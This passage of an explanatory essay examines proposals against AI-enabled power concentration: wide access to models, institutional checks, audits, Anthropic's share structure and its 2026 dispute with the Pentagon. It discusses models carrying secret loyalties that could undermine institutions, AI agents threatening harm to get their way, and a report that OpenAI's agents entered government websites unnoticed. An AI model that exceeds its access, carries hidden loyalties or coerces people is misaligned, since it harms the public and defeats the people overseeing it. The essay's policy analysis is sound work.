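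Dickens had objected to wide access in August, before Naam's interview appeared. He shares the fear of concentrated power, and writes that if superintelligence arrives, people will keep their civil liberties only if those who control the AI allow it. But he thinks spreading superintelligence widely would increase the risk of catastrophe. If attacking is easier than defending, a few malicious people could do enormous damage. Many powerful AI agents with different goals might also go to war, or threaten torture to get their way and then carry it out.

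Wide access also depends on whoever builds the AI giving it away. Dickens sketches a gradual method that might solve this problem. A developer gives everyone a capable assistant, then repeatedly builds a slightly better one and gives everyone that too. Each improvement must be small enough that all the older AIs together could still defeat the new one. A developer who kept a new model to itself would then face a conflict with the rest of the world that it could not win. Dickens puts the method's chances at perhaps 1 to 10 per cent.

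Computing power could make the method fail even if every improvement was small. Suppose AI power is the quality of the model multiplied by the computing power behind it. A developer with a tenth of the world's computers would need a model nine times as good as everyone else's to match the rest of the world combined. With half of the world's computers, any improvement would put it ahead. Giving people a copy of a model does little to spread power if they have nothing to run it on.

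Naam and Dickens disagree partly about facts. Naam says he would reconsider if he believed that a model by itself could pose "a material extinction risk". Dickens believes that superintelligence could, and wants an international treaty against building it. If Dickens is right about the danger, wide access to superintelligence could create many chances for the same disaster, whereas if Naam is right, a single project would concentrate power dangerously to prevent an unlikely disaster. Their positions are closer on AI systems well short of superintelligence, since Dickens's method begins by giving everybody an assistant.

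### Safeguards within a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse's seven safety features for a single US project would restrain its leaders somewhat, but most of the features deal better with AI that disobeys than with leaders who misuse AI that obeys. A perfectly reliable model might never cross a danger threshold, yet it would be the most useful kind for a president who wanted to stay in power. The project's board could resist that president only if he could neither dismiss nor ignore its members. Anonymous objections depend on human workers knowing what is going on, and fewer may know once AI does most of the research.

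Dividing power over AI among several institutions would help prevent abuse. One agency could train the models, another could test them, and the armed forces and the police could be required to get Congress's approval before using them. Davidson and colleagues also want to give several institutions the means to stop a coup. If Congress and the courts had capable AI of their own, for example, they would not have to rely on the executive's systems to find out what the executive was doing.

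But separate institutions can collude, as in Forethought's scenario of an elected leader who joins forces with an AI company. They may also slow a government down when it needs to respond quickly, and officials will cite this as a reason to bypass them. If the institutions all use copies of the same model, a secret loyalty in that model would undermine all of them at once, so it would be safer for Congress to buy its AI from a different developer than the executive branch does.

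Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the report by Davidson and colleagues, recommends building restraints into the AI itself. Developers would add rules against helping with a coup to the documents that define model behavior and to their contracts with governments. Models that assist with AI research would refuse to insert secret loyalties into other models. Such rules could restore some of the protection people lose when a coup no longer requires the cooperation of soldiers and officials. But whoever controls a model's training can train the rules out of it, so they are only as reliable as the controls on that person.

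### Outside audits

Outside auditors could notice what insiders miss or conceal. In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, published that month by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits will take place every year from 2028.

The federal government has relied on the companies instead. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment that leaves audits to the companies' own boards. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, complains that no public authority will receive the reports or be able to impose penalties. Days before the signing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had got into websites of the Commerce Department and the agency that regulates financial markets. The company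 hadn't noticed at the time, so its board couldn't have reported it then.

Annual audits have limits too. In Cotra's scenario, a company could move far ahead of everyone else between audits. Even a careful auditor might miss a secret loyalty, so Forethought wants auditors to examine a model's training data and training code as well as the model itself. A state generally can't regulate the federal government, so the Illinois law wouldn't give anyone the right to inspect a project run by the president.

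### Anthropic's trust and its founders

A company can divide power internally. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and its filing set out an unusual arrangement, which Fortune described that month in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, one special share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote, and the seven co-founders hold it through their own holding company. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, but doing so would not reduce that vote. The special share loses its 50.1 per cent vote if fewer than three co-founders remain in the holding company for 90 days.

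Public shareholders therefore have almost no control, although they supplied $81.3 billion in what *Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026) calls the largest initial offering on record. This helps safety in one way, because angry investors can't vote the directors out if the board delays a profitable model because it failed a test. The trustees also have less financial reason to hurry than the founders and employees, whose stakes were worth about $433 billion at the end of the first day of trading.

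The arrangement gives much less protection against the founders. Trustees can appoint directors who would stop a founder from misusing the company's AI, but only if they learn about it in time. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended. Voters did not choose the trustees or the founders, and nobody outside the company can remove them if they turn out to be wrong about what is good for humanity. They might well use their power better than shareholders would, but people who share Locke's worry about unchecked power would want more than a good opinion of those who hold it.

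### Anthropic and the Defense Department

A dispute in 2026 tested whether a company can refuse a government. Anthropic let the US Defense Department use Claude, but its contracts prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a timeline from the later court opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and on 26 February it refused. On 3 March he formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

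Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because Hegseth had acted under two laws, and the courts disagreed. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one of the designations. She found it "unlawful retaliation" and saw no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin also blocked a government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order that would have stopped military contractors from doing any business with it.

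On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found no retaliation and took seriously Hegseth's argument that an AI model with too many restrictions might cause a military operation to fail by shutting down partway through. Anthropic answered that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights.

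On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases.

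Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call the dispute "a warning shot". A company that refuses to let its AI watch the whole population is acting much like the South Korean commander, but its refusal is easier to get round, because a president may need ten commanders to agree but only one AI supplier. If five suppliers each independently have an even chance of refusing, the chance that all five refuse is about 3 per cent. The competition that Naam favours protects people from a dominant company, but it also makes each company's refusal less effective against a government.

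The Pentagon also has a reasonable point that nobody elected Anthropic, and that an army that depends on a supplier's conscience has given that supplier some control over national defence. Cotra fears the same kind of dependence, and "any lawful use" resembles her proposal that AI should obey the law instead of the company.

How much legal limits on AI protect people depends on what the law allows and who interprets it. The NSA collected nearly everyone's phone records for years under court orders that an oversight board later found to have no proper legal basis. An AI that accepted the government's secret reading of the law would have helped the NSA collect them. Congress could reduce the problem by passing a law that forbids mass surveillance with AI and letting independent testers check that the government's systems comply. The limit would then apply whichever company won the contract.
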